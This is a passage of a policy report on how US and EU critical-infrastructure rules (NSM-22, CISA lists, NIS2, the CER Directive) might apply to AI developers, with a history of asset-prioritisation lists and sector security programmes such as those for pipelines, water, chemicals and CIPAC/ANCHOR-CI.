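Sector status treats a giant company and a small supplier much the same, so two presidents have asked for shorter lists. Section 9 of Obama's Executive Order 13636 required a yearly list of infrastructure at risk of a catastrophic cyber incident. The secretary of homeland security notified the owners confidentially, and they could ask for reconsideration.

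Section 9 of Obama's order told the secretary not to list commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. This exception matters for AI because a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to looks much like a consumer service, and a model that businesses rent looks much like a commercial product. A data centre that supported a vital service might have been easier to list.

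Biden replaced this exercise with the list of Systemically Important Entities, which CISA's director draws up from the lead agencies' priorities. The definition in NSM-22 has no exception for technology products, but it covers only organisations that control critical infrastructure, so someone would first have to decide that a developer's models or computing sites qualified.

Being on the list places no new legal duty on a company. Federal agencies are supposed to use the list to decide who receives information and other help first, and regulators are supposed to consider it when they write and apply security requirements. A listed bank could therefore face stricter rules from its existing regulators. An AI developer has no comparable regulator, so the main effect of listing would probably be more attention from CISA.

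After the memorandum came out, CISA said it had begun work on the list, which would also meet the section 9 requirement. Freshfields says the list will not be public, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether CISA has finished it or included any AI company. If Trump revokes NSM-22 but leaves Obama's order in place, the older section 9 process would presumably return, along with its exception for technology products.

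The table sets out how each consequence would apply to a large AI developer in early December 2026.

| Consequence | Legal source | Automatic with sector status? | Does it reach an AI developer through the information technology sector today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Presidential directives; defence authorisation act for 2021 | Yes | Yes, CISA |
| Free services and threat intelligence | CISA's powers under the Homeland Security Act | No, companies must ask and CISA must have capacity | Yes, in principle |
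| Secrecy for information given voluntarily | Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | No, the information must qualify | Probably, though developers may doubt whether weights count |
| Protection from lawsuits over threat sharing | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Does not depend on sector status | Yes, until December 11 unless Congress renews it |
| Incident reports within 72 hours and ransom reports within 24 | CIRCIA | No, it needs a final rule and the company must meet its criteria | Not yet, but probably once the rule takes effect |
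| Compulsory security standards | Separate laws for particular industries | No | No general standards for the sector |
| Electricity reliability standards | Energy Policy Act of 2005 | No, they depend on a company's role in the grid | No, unless it also has a regulated role in the grid |
| Emergency orders over the grid | 16 U.S.C. § 824o-1 | No, the president must declare an emergency | Mainly through its power supply |
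| Heavier sentences for attackers | Cyber Security Enhancement Act of 2002; sentencing guidelines | No, a judge decides in each case | Possibly, but sector status is not required |
| Listing as a Systemically Important Entity | NSM-22; Executive Order 13636 | No, CISA chooses | Possibly, but the list is secret |

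## How do the European Union's rules differ?

An American company in a critical infrastructure sector gets help and takes on few duties, but in the European Union (EU), a company in a listed sector has legal duties once it is large enough, and the authorities can fine it for neglecting them. The rules come mainly from two laws of December 2022. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, deals with cybersecurity. *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, deals with other threats to essential services, from floods to sabotage. Neither lists AI developers, model weights or training corpora, so their status depends on how well they fit categories that lawmakers wrote for other purposes.

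A directive tells the EU's member states what their national laws must achieve. Companies answer to those national laws, which can be stricter than the directive and can be passed late. In July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU law, decided to take Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court over the NIS2 directive, according to CDE Almería's *The Commission is taking Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands* (2026). Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

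### Who falls under NIS2

NIS2 sorts organisations by sector and size. Annex I lists types of organisation in eleven "sectors of high criticality", including energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. Annex II does the same for seven other sectors, including food, manufacturing and research. The size threshold comes from the EU's standard definition of a medium-sized enterprise. An organisation is big enough if it has at least 50 staff, or if its annual turnover and its balance sheet both exceed €10 million.

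An organisation that passes both tests and operates in the EU has the duties without an official having to decide that it is vital. Under the first NIS directive, of 2016, each government chose its own operators of essential services, with uneven results.

NIS2 covers telecoms providers and the companies that run the internet's address system, whatever their size. A government can also bring in a small organisation that is the country's only provider of an essential service, or whose failure could endanger public safety. This power extends only to types of organisation listed in the annexes, so a government could not use it on an AI developer that fits none of them. But NIS2 also lets states adopt stricter cybersecurity rules of their own, which probably leaves room for a national law on AI developers.

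NIS2 divides organisations into "essential" and "important" entities. Large organisations in Annex I sectors are essential. An organisation is large if it has at least 250 staff, or turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Most other organisations the directive covers are important. Both groups have the same security duties, but the authorities can audit essential entities regularly and check them at random, while they act against important entities only after seeing evidence of non-compliance.

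Each member state also had to draw up a list of these organisations by April 2025. Companies must supply their contact details and the ranges of internet addresses they use. CISA has no comparable register.

### Security measures, incident reports and penalties

Article 21 of NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures in ten areas. Access control and asset management affect who can copy a model's weights. Backups protect against losing the weights, and supplier security matters to a developer that rents its chips. The other areas are risk analysis, incident handling, secure software development, staff training, encryption, strong authentication and checks on whether the measures work.

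The article doesn't specify which attackers the defences must stop. An organisation has to weigh the state of the art, the cost, its own size and exposure, and the likelihood and severity of an incident, including harm to society and the economy. A regulator could use that last factor to demand more of a company with a frontier model than of an ordinary software firm the same size. The company could reply that defences against ordinary criminals were proportionate and that it was not responsible for stopping a foreign intelligence service.

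Article 23 requires reports of significant incidents. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The organisation reports in stages:

1. Within 24 hours of learning of the incident, it sends an early warning, noting any suspicion of a malicious attack or of effects in other countries.
2. Within 72 hours of learning of the incident, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and any technical traces of the attacker.
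3. Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report on the likely cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and a final one later.

The national response team is supposed to answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and to give technical help if the organisation asks. So the EU system imposes duties but also offers some of the same assistance as CISA.

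A theft of weights could count as a significant incident even if the model kept running, because the risk of financial loss is enough. For cloud, data centre, managed service and some other providers, an October 2024 Commission regulation treats the theft of their own trade secrets as significant. In the United States, CISA still has not brought its reporting rule into force.

Under Article 20, directors must approve and oversee the security measures and take training, and they can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. If an essential entity ignores an order to fix its failings, the authorities can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive holding a management role there. They can issue binding orders to important entities too, but cannot seek such a ban.

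Each state must set a maximum fine for breaches of Articles 21 and 23. For essential entities, that maximum must be at least the higher of €10 million or 2% of the whole corporate group's worldwide annual turnover. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. If a group had €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be at least €400 million for an essential entity and €280 million for an important one.

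### Critical entities under the CER Directive

The CER Directive is closer to what Americans mean by designation. National governments assess the risks to essential services and name individual organisations. An organisation qualifies if it provides an essential service in one of eleven sectors, if it operates and has its critical infrastructure in the country naming it, and if an incident would significantly disrupt the service or others that depend on it. In judging the disruption, officials consider the number of users, how much other sectors depend on the service, the organisation's market share, the area affected and the alternatives available.

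The CER Directive sets no minimum size for critical entities. DLA Piper's *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the example of a small water company that is below the NIS2 threshold but could still be a critical entity. Governments have a month to notify the organisations they designate. Most organisations then have ten months to meet their duties, which include assessing risks of every kind, keeping a tested resilience plan and, in some cases, checking the backgrounds of staff in sensitive posts. They must report serious disruptions within 24 hours and follow up within a month.

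Digital infrastructure is one of the eleven sectors and includes cloud and data centre providers, but the main CER duties do not apply to them. *NIS 2 Directive, Preamble 31-40* explains why in recital 31, part of the explanatory text that precedes the directive's articles. Digital infrastructure consists essentially of information systems, and NIS2 already requires their owners to protect them both physically and from hackers. The main legal effect of naming a data centre as a critical entity is therefore to make it essential under NIS2 whatever its size, a status that large data centre operators already have.

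Governments had until July 17, 2026, to identify their critical entities, and several missed the date. The Commission had already decided in April to take seven states to court for not passing the necessary national laws: Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden (Chronicle.lu, 2026). In late August, the Portuguese body in charge expected to need "months" more (Executive Digest, *Portugal atrasa definição das infraestruturas críticas em plena ameaça de ciberataques*, 2026). Denmark was still working through its list in November (Teige, *Denmark Misses a Security Deadline*, 2026). DLA Piper expects Germany and the Czech Republic to have organisations assess themselves instead of waiting for officials to name them. There does not seem to be a public count of critical entities across the EU, so it is hard to say what share of the work governments had finished.

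### Companies that only train and serve models

NIS2 is hardest to apply to a company that trains models and sells access to them but doesn't rent out computers or run data centres for others. None of the directive's categories was written for such a company, though four might cover it if it is big enough.

| NIS2 heading | Why a developer might fit | Why it might not | Status if large |
|---|---|---|---|
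| Cloud computing service provider | Customers use the model remotely and pay for as much as they need | Customers get answers and do not administer computing resources | Essential |
| Managed service provider | Its agents or engineers may run customers' systems for them | Replying to questions is not running a customer's systems | Essential |
| Research organisation | It develops models in order to sell them | Selling a service may have replaced research as its main goal | Important |
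| Online search engine | Its chatbot may search the whole web for users | Many models and products do not search the web | Important |

The cloud heading is the most likely to cover an established developer. NIS2 defines a cloud service as one that enables "on-demand administration" of, and remote access to, a flexible pool of shared computing resources. Read strictly, this describes renting servers, and a person using a chatbot doesn't administer anything. Recital 33 is broader. It counts software and applications as computing resources, and it includes software as a service, meaning programs that customers use over the internet, among the kinds of cloud computing. A model that businesses call from their own programs looks much like software as a service. But so does nearly every online service, and lawmakers would have had little reason to list search engines and social networks separately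 if the cloud heading already covered them all.

The research heading suits a younger laboratory with no major product. It covers organisations whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use, excluding educational institutions. Recital 36 lists providing a service as one way of using the results, so selling access to a model would not by itself exclude a laboratory. A company that spent most of its money serving hundreds of millions of users could more easily argue that research was no longer its primary goal.

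The heading a developer falls under affects the fine and also whether EU countries can enforce the rules against it. If an American developer without an office in the EU offers cloud services there, it must appoint a representative in one of the member states, and any state where it operates can take legal action if it doesn't. NIS2 has no such rule for research organisations, which answer to the country where they are established. A laboratory in California that is only a research organisation could therefore be out of reach in practice.

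National authorities would decide these questions first, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the last word if a dispute reached it. Until then, a developer with large European sales would be wise to prepare to be regulated as a cloud computing provider, because it could not safely assume that it falls outside NIS2. Governments could not rely on NIS2 to protect the developer's weights either.

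The CER Directive fits even less well. Its sectors include neither research nor managed services, so a developer could qualify only under a digital infrastructure heading, such as cloud provider. To designate a developer, a government would also need to find critical infrastructure on its own territory, which would be difficult if the company kept its weights and servers in the United States.

### Cloud providers and data centre operators

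A cloud provider that hosts models for developers clearly falls under NIS2, in the digital infrastructure sector, even if it also trains its own models, as Google, Microsoft and Amazon do. A large provider is classed as an essential entity. The duties apply to the organisation and the systems it uses to operate or provide its services, so a company with both businesses cannot easily argue that they exclude its models. It might be able to if a separate company within the group owned and ran the models, because NIS2 defines an entity as a single legal person.

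The digital infrastructure sector in NIS2 also includes data centre operators that sell space, power, cooling and connections to other firms. The directive's definition of a data centre service covers the buildings and the equipment for power and environmental control, so an attack on the cooling system could be a reportable incident.

Recital 35 of NIS2 excludes "in-house corporate data centres" that the owner operates for its own purposes. A developer that trained its models in its own data centre would not become a data centre provider by doing so, and NIS2 would apply to the site only if the company fell under another heading. The directive would cover the same building if an outside operator ran it. This exception makes some sense for a law meant to keep services running, since an in-house site has no outside customers who depend on it, but less sense for protecting weights, which are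 worth stealing whoever runs the site.

### What this means for weights and corpora

NIS2 protects data as part of an organisation's information systems. Its definition of a "network and information system" includes the digital data that devices store and process for their own operation and use, which would normally include model weights on a server and a training corpus in storage. Its definition of security covers confidentiality, integrity and authenticity as well as availability, so copying a file without permission or secretly altering it is an incident. This is an advantage over the American definition, which fits theft poorly.

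But the directive does not regulate the weights themselves. Suppose a developer that does not fall under NIS2 stores its weights with a cloud provider that does. The provider must secure its servers and, if thieves break in and cause considerable damage to the developer, report the theft. If one of the developer's employees downloads the weights to a laptop and sells them, the provider may have done nothing wrong, and the developer may have had no duty under NIS2 to prevent it. No one has a duty under the directive to protect a copy that is already on a thief's computer.

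The rules also leave a gap for training corpora. Altering a corpus on a covered company's servers is an incident, but an attacker who plants misleading pages on the public web for the company to collect has not necessarily touched its systems. The company would have to treat data quality as part of its own risk management, and Article 21 does not mention training data.

The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models, so the gap in NIS2 is less serious for these developers.

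### Proposed changes to NIS2

The Commission has proposed changing NIS2 in two stages, and neither appears to add AI developers to the directive's list. On January 20, 2026, it published amendments to the directive together with a new Cybersecurity Act. Linklaters' *EU to revamp cyber legislation* (2026) reports that the amendments would extend NIS2 to operators of submarine data cables. They would also simplify the rules on which country supervises a company that operates in several.

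The change most likely to affect AI companies is a new size category, "small mid-caps". heise's *Cybersecurity*, a German technology news report, describes these as companies that have outgrown the medium-sized limits but have fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million on the balance sheet. Those in Annex I sectors would generally become important instead of essential. For example, a developer with 300 staff and €100 million in turnover is essential today if it counts as a cloud provider. Under the proposal it would be important, with no routine audits and a lower ceiling on fines. Supervision would then depend slightly more on headcount and turnover, which are poor guides to how dangerous a stolen model would be.

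Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states meet, must both agree to the amendments. The Council's *Progress report* (2026) shows that the states were still discussing them in May, and there is no sign that the two institutions have adopted them since.

The other changes are in the Digital Omnibus, a wider package from November 2025 meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would let companies file their NIS2 incident reports through a single EU portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the tests and deadlines in Article 23 would stay the same. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several governments objected to the portal, partly because they thought collecting the reports in one place could endanger national security.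 On October 21, 2026, the states agreed on a joint position, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, but Parliament must also agree before the changes can become law.

The EU may have a better opportunity to settle the status of AI developers in 2027. By October 17 of that year, the Commission must review whether the sectors, sizes and types of organisation in NIS2 still reflect what matters to the economy and society, and it can propose new legislation if they do not. Adding one line to an annex, "providers of general-purpose AI models", would give every such company above the size threshold the duties described here.

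## Why has it been hard to say which assets are critical?

Before NIS2, governments in Europe and North America tried to name critical assets or operators one by one, and few people trusted the results. NIS2 instead selects companies by sector and size, which are crude measures of importance but easy to check. A list of critical AI models would run into the same difficulties as the earlier lists.

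### The National Asset Database

The first American list of critical assets had 160 sites. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drew it up in the summer of 2003 by looking for places where an attack would kill large numbers of people or do catastrophic economic damage. The secretary, Tom Ridge, asked state governors to protect them. Congress pressed for a ranked list, so the department added more sites and then asked the states for theirs. *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006), an audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, records how the list grew.

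| Date | Entries | Source of the new entries |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2003 | 160 | The department's own risk assessment |
| Later in 2003 | 1,849 | The department, in sectors such as chemicals, finance and transport |
| February 2004 | 28,368 | A first request to state and local governments |
| January 2006 | 77,069 | A second request to the states, made in July 2004 |

The department first asked for anything whose loss in an attack would be catastrophic for life or the economy, but did not say how much damage counted as catastrophic. The replies included Old MacDonald's petting zoo, a bean festival, a flea market and a beach at the end of a street. State officials were repeatedly surprised to learn that these entries were in a national database, and one thought the department should delete the whole batch.

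The second request set minimum sizes for some categories, such as refineries that could process more than 225,000 barrels a day. But the department kept its guidance general because it wanted states to submit anything they considered important, and it removed only duplicates. The submissions included an ice cream parlour, a tackle shop and a casket company. The states also counted assets differently. California entered the whole Bay Area rail network as one asset, while New York entered 739 stations separately. Indiana ended up with 8,591 assets, more than any other state and about 50% more than New York. Only 399 of the 3,773 shopping malls in the database met the department's minimum size.

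The database was also incomplete. Companies in finance, defence and telecommunications held back information because they feared that competitors or lawyers would see it. When the department asked each sector's lead agency for its most important assets, the information technology sector had still not replied eight months later. The DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the database did not accurately represent the country's critical infrastructure. In the database, 11,018 entries were marked as nationally significant, 32,631 were marked as not significant, and the rest were undecided.

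The department replied that critics had misunderstood the database, which was an inventory for analysts to filter. The Congressional Research Service noted that many critics did assume it was, or should be, a list of the most critical assets. The department had a point, because emergency planners need to know about places that are hardly vital to the nation, such as schools, which serve as shelters. Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data, a federal mapping database, similarly includes truck driving schools and cruise terminals, which could matter in a particular emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service, it doesn't give any asset a special status.

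This was a problem because the department also wanted to use the database to help divide up grant money. In 2005, managers of several grant programmes made little use of it because they didn't know it well or didn't trust it. They used it more in 2006, the year the department cut security grants to New York and Washington by 40%. CBS News reported that the audit supported the two cities' complaint that the department had misjudged their risks. The audit does not show that the database caused the cuts, since the department also used other data.

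### Two of four thresholds

Congress stepped in with a law in 2007. It kept the database but also required a single prioritised list, updated every year, of assets whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. The department produced this list through the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, which it had started in 2006. States and federal agencies nominate an asset by describing a realistic scenario for its loss, and the scenario must exceed at least two of four thresholds:

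- deaths that follow immediately from the event;
- direct and indirect economic costs in the first year;
- the length of time for which a large part of a city would have to evacuate;
- severe damage to the country's national security capabilities.

Level 1 assets are those whose loss could do damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the September 11 attacks. Level 2 has lower thresholds. The exact figures are not public.

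The department took several years to settle on these tests. Until 2009 it judged Level 2 assets by capacity, such as a transit system's daily passengers, which made it hard to compare a railway with a refinery. After the change, the list fell from 3,248 entries for 2009 to 1,656 for 2011, as GAO reported in 2013. The department never approved a list for 2010. Energy's share of the entries dropped from 18.3% to 2.7% over the same period, presumably more because of the new tests than any change in energy's importance to the country.

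Officials soon made two exceptions. They noticed that a collapse of the financial system would kill few people immediately and would not empty cities, so they admitted assets that met only the Level 1 economic threshold. They also admitted assets under a specific and credible threat, whatever the likely consequences. By 2012 these exceptions had added about 60 entries.

The thresholds kept sites such as petting zoos off the list, which had 1,404 assets as of May 2021, 88 of them at Level 1. CISA had rejected most of the 421 assets that states had nominated since 2018, often because the nominators had not documented the costs or shown that deaths would be "prompt".

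But when GAO interviewed the list's intended users for a 2022 report, nine of twelve CISA advisers and all ten outside officials and industry representatives questioned its value. One reason was that the thresholds were designed for a single event at a single place, while cyberattacks were among the threats that worried them most. CISA officials gave the example of a large electrical transformer. Losing one might have little effect, but an attacker who exploited the same flaw in many at once could black out a region, and no individual transformer would qualify for the list. Water officials preparing for a hurricane in 2017 found that the list could include a major hospital but leave out the water system without which the hospital would have to evacuate.

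The estimates were also doubtful. One CISA adviser, who had been given two weeks to check dozens of assets, called them "a total guess." Some states said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed.

No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories sent updates in any year from 2017 to 2021. Those that did had a financial motive, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bases some grants on terrorism risk and counts listed assets when it calculates that risk. CISA officials said states often nominated borderline cases for this reason. GAO calculated in 2013 that adding or removing as few as two Level 2 assets per city would change the risk scores of 5 of the 31 cities receiving one type of grant. CISA staff reviewing new nominations also found facilities that had closed without the states noticing.

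The programme had some successes. For example, CISA staff can search the list for vulnerable sites in the path of an approaching hurricane. But one senior official told GAO that the programme no longer identified significant assets that CISA didn't already know about, and that the staff's time would be better spent elsewhere. CISA felt unable to change the programme much because the law required the list and FEMA's grant formula relied on it.

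### From assets to functions

CISA's 55 National Critical Functions were meant to deal with some of these problems. The agency starts with a function, such as supplying water, and divides it into smaller functions. It then identifies the systems that perform them, such as public water systems, and the assets that make up those systems, such as treatment plants. Starting with the function makes it easier to see that a hospital depends on a pumping station.

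CISA used the functions to analyse the effects of COVID-19, and used them again in May 2021 after a cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted fuel supplies across much of the southeastern United States. It warned that a long shutdown would fill storage tanks on the Gulf Coast and force refineries to slow down, while demand for fuel trucks on the East Coast would exceed supply, effects that a list of important pipelines would not have shown.

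Users struggled with the new approach too. Only 7 of the 25 people GAO asked both knew of it and supported it, and others did not understand how it related to setting priorities. Two regional advisers complained that because CISA had not ranked the 55 functions, everything was equally critical. Responsibility was also hard to assign, since every sector protects sensitive information and 14 sectors manage hazardous materials. The analysis still ends with individual assets, so someone has to decide which matter most.

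### Europe's early lists

The European Union's first attempt to identify critical assets produced very few. Under *Council Directive 2008/114/EC* (2008), each member state looked for critical infrastructure on its territory whose loss would seriously affect at least two member states. The directive applied only to energy and transport. Governments identified the assets, though the Commission could suggest candidates or help if asked.

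By December 2020, EU member states had designated 94 pieces of European critical infrastructure, two-thirds of them in three countries in central and eastern Europe, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)829* (2020). The cross-border test and the narrow choice of sectors, which excluded hospitals and banks, explain much of the low total. An evaluation in 2019 also found that some of the directive's provisions were too general and that parts of it added little for many states. A government that already protected a power station under its own law had little reason to negotiate a European label for it. The CER Directive replaced the scheme in October 2024.

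The first NIS directive, of 2016, left governments to decide which services were essential, and their lists varied widely. Each government had to list the essential services in seven sectors and then identify the operators that provided them. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019), governments reported between 12 and 87 essential services each, and the number bore little relation to a country's size. For electricity, Estonia listed only "electricity supply", which could cover almost any power company. Portugal listed distribution and transmission but left out generation, which Denmark included.

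The number of operators varied even more, from 20 in one country to 10,897 in another, with an average of 633, Agence Europe reported. If that average covers all 28 states then in the EU, the total was about 17,700, and one country accounted for roughly three-fifths of it. Governments also set their own thresholds. For example, a country might count a water supplier only if it distributed more than five million cubic metres a year (EUbusiness, 2019). The Commission had trouble comparing the results because only 15 countries sent substantial data on time and none had to name the operators.

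NIS2's size rule removed most of this discretion, so two countries applying it to the same company should reach the same answer. But the rule also covers large companies that a country could easily replace.

### Would a list of critical AI models work better?

If Congress told CISA to keep a list of critical AI models like its list of physical assets, CISA would first have to decide what counts as one entry. A developer may store the same weights in several data centres, sell smaller versions of the model and update it every few weeks. Officials could list all of this as one entry, as California did with its rail network, or as dozens, as New York did with its stations. The prioritisation programme defines an asset as a single facility with a fixed location, which fits a data centre much better than a file.

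The thresholds would not help much either. The sudden loss of a model would rarely kill people immediately or force a city to evacuate, so it would have to qualify on economic cost and national security together, or on economic cost alone through the exception officials made for financial collapse. The cost would depend on how quickly users could switch to a rival model, and nobody has much experience of that on a national scale. A developer known to be a target of foreign spies could qualify under the exception for credible threats, without any estimate of the damage a theft would do.

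Incentives would distort nominations as well. A state might nominate its data centres hoping for larger grants. A young company might want the label to impress customers, while a large one might keep quiet if it expected regulation to follow, much as banks and telecoms firms held back information in 2006. CISA could avoid some of this by choosing the entries itself, as the department did with its original 160. That would be practical because there are few frontier developers.

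The transformer example provides a good argument for listing models. If hundreds of hospitals relied on the same model, a fault in it could affect them all on the same day. A list of hospitals would miss that risk, because each hospital might not be important enough to list on its own.

The hardest problem is keeping a list up to date. The physical list changed by a net of only 38 entries between 2018 and 2021, yet it still included closed facilities. AI models are replaced much faster. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus as its most capable model in March 2024, and in June it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better on most of the company's own tests.

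Suppose a yearly list closes to nominations at the end of September and applies from the following January to December. A model released just before the deadline that stays at the frontier for six months will be outdated from April, for the last nine months that the list applies. By the end of December, the list will also omit every model released in the previous fifteen months, which is enough time for two newer generations to appear.

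CISA could update the list every month, but people who use such lists want them to be stable. One reason the department changed its criteria in 2009 was that Level 2 assets came on and off the list from year to year, which made planning difficult. A model that newer ones have surpassed may also still matter. A hospital might keep using one it has tested thoroughly, and would suffer if the model failed. A thief, however, has less reason to steal the weights once comparable open-weight models are free to download. Officials worried about outages would therefore keep a model on the list longer than officials worried about theft would.

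Listing developers as Systemically Important Entities would avoid most of this turnover. A rule based on a model's properties, like California's, would cover a new model on its release day without a nomination, though officials would have to keep the cut-off up to date.

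## Why have designated sectors often stayed poorly protected?

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure has not determined whether anyone can compel its companies to protect themselves. Clinton's 1996 list of vital infrastructures gave oil and gas, water supply, electric power and banking the same official status. By 2021, power companies and banks had spent years under inspectors who could penalise them for poor security, but pipeline companies had not. That year, criminals with one stolen password brought about the shutdown of the country's largest fuel pipeline.

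### Pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has had legal power over pipeline security since 2001, but for almost twenty years its guidelines for companies were voluntary. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found that TSA's pipeline security staff had fallen from 14 people to one in 2014, then risen to six. The guidelines asked operators to identify their own critical facilities, and the operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had identified none.

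On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries close to half of the fuel used on the East Coast, found ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, on its business computers. The attackers had entered through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. They did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down for five days as a precaution and paid about $4.4 million in ransom. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. Colonial had earlier postponed a voluntary cybersecurity review that TSA had offered.

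TSA issued its first binding directive twenty days after the attack. It told the operators of about 100 critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and report gaps between their practices and the old guidelines. A second directive in July required specific defences. Companies complained that it was too rigid for industrial equipment, so a year later TSA rewrote it to require results, such as keeping office networks separate from control systems, and let each operator propose how to achieve them.

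TSA could move this quickly because Congress had given it the power long before. But the directives are emergency measures that lapse unless TSA renews them, and it did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

### Water systems

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads the water sector, but it has much weaker legal power over cybersecurity. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to certify to the EPA that they have done so, but they do not have to submit the assessments.

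In March 2023 the EPA tried to go further without a new law. States already inspect public water systems every few years for sanitary defects. The agency issued a memorandum requiring these inspections to cover the cybersecurity of the equipment that treats and pumps water. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two national associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had imposed a new rule without the public consultation the law requires, and that small utilities could not afford it. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before the court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

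Six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device was reachable from the internet and apparently still had its factory password. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. A basic inspection finds faults like a factory password, though even under the memorandum an inspector might not have reached Aliquippa in time. In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the 2018 law.

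Many water systems are tiny, which makes any rule hard to apply. In McKay's *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026), James Lewis, a researcher who helped shape earlier American cyber policy, recalls local facilities with about 12 employees, one of whom "does cybersecurity in his spare time". Ordering such a utility to improve its defences would achieve little unless somebody also supplied money or staff.

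### Chemical plants

The chemical industry had a working security programme and lost it. From 2007, companies holding more than set amounts of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. Officials identified the high-risk sites, about 3,200 in the programme's last years, and sorted them into four tiers. Those sites had to write security plans that met 18 standards, covering matters such as fences, deliveries and cybersecurity, and inspectors checked that the sites followed their plans. The government also checked people with access to the chemicals against its terrorist watchlist.

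Congress had always given the programme an expiry date, and in July 2023 it failed to extend it in time. Nobody had shown that the programme didn't work. CISA said afterwards that more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap, which suggests that companies needed checking. Senator Rand Paul's objection blocked the extension, and he has since held up the renewal of the law on sharing cyber threat information. In the summer of 2026, HSToday, a homeland security magazine, was still calling the programme "former".

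### The end of CIPAC

Where companies had no binding rules, their security depended on cooperation with the government. In March 2025 the administration ended the main legal basis for that cooperation, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which dated from 2006. American law normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public, keep public records and have a balanced membership. CIPAC exempted each sector's council of companies from those requirements so that members could discuss their weaknesses with officials in private.

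Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, abolished CIPAC. Smart Cities Dive reports that the administration explained this only with vague statements that CIPAC was too inflexible for modern threats. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cybersecurity working group's findings with the government.

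In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official recalls that the old councils had stagnant membership and gave advice of uneven quality. Each council also covered only one sector, while a flaw in a cloud service can affect hospitals, pipelines and banks on the same day. Companies could still talk to the government through other bodies, such as the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, but the official thought none of them replaced the councils as a regular forum.

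### How ANCHOR-CI works

The replacement came more than fifteen months later, on July 1, 2026. The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) allows four types of council:

- sector councils, which continue the old ones, with companies and trade associations on one side and government agencies on the other;
- cross-sector councils, for threats or dependencies that affect several sectors;
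- industry councils, for industries that do not fit neatly into one sector;
- regional councils, for the risks of a particular area.

The main change is who chooses the members. Under CIPAC, industries picked their own representatives. Now a lead agency can recommend members, but CISA's director approves them and can remove them or appoint others. FDD thinks this could let CISA bring people together faster when a threat appears, but warns that companies will not share sensitive information unless they trust how members are selected. Kelly Rae Murray, who used to run CISA's chemical security office, points out in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that the founding notice leaves out much of what was in CIPAC's charter, including ethics requirements and rules for meetings. Bylaws may add these later.

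Accounts conflict on whether members have the legal protection they had before. FDD says ANCHOR-CI preserves it, while Smart Cities Dive reports that the liability protections are gone. They may mean different protections. ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the law on advisory committees, according to the notice quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, so its councils can meet in private. But privacy alone does not stop regulators or plaintiffs from using what a company reveals. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's information sharing centre, told Smart Cities Dive that the government needs to address those legal risks. In November the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes no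 decision.

The new system is also easy to end. It runs for two years at a time, and HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* says the secretary may extend it under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act. Congress did not create CIPAC either. It had only authorised the department to set up such committees, so Noem could abolish CIPAC without a vote.

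The industry council is probably the most useful new feature for AI companies. Murray lists data centre operators, cloud providers and advanced technology firms among the businesses that did not fit naturally into the old structure. CISA could give AI developers a council without anyone first creating a sector for them.

### CISA with a third fewer staff

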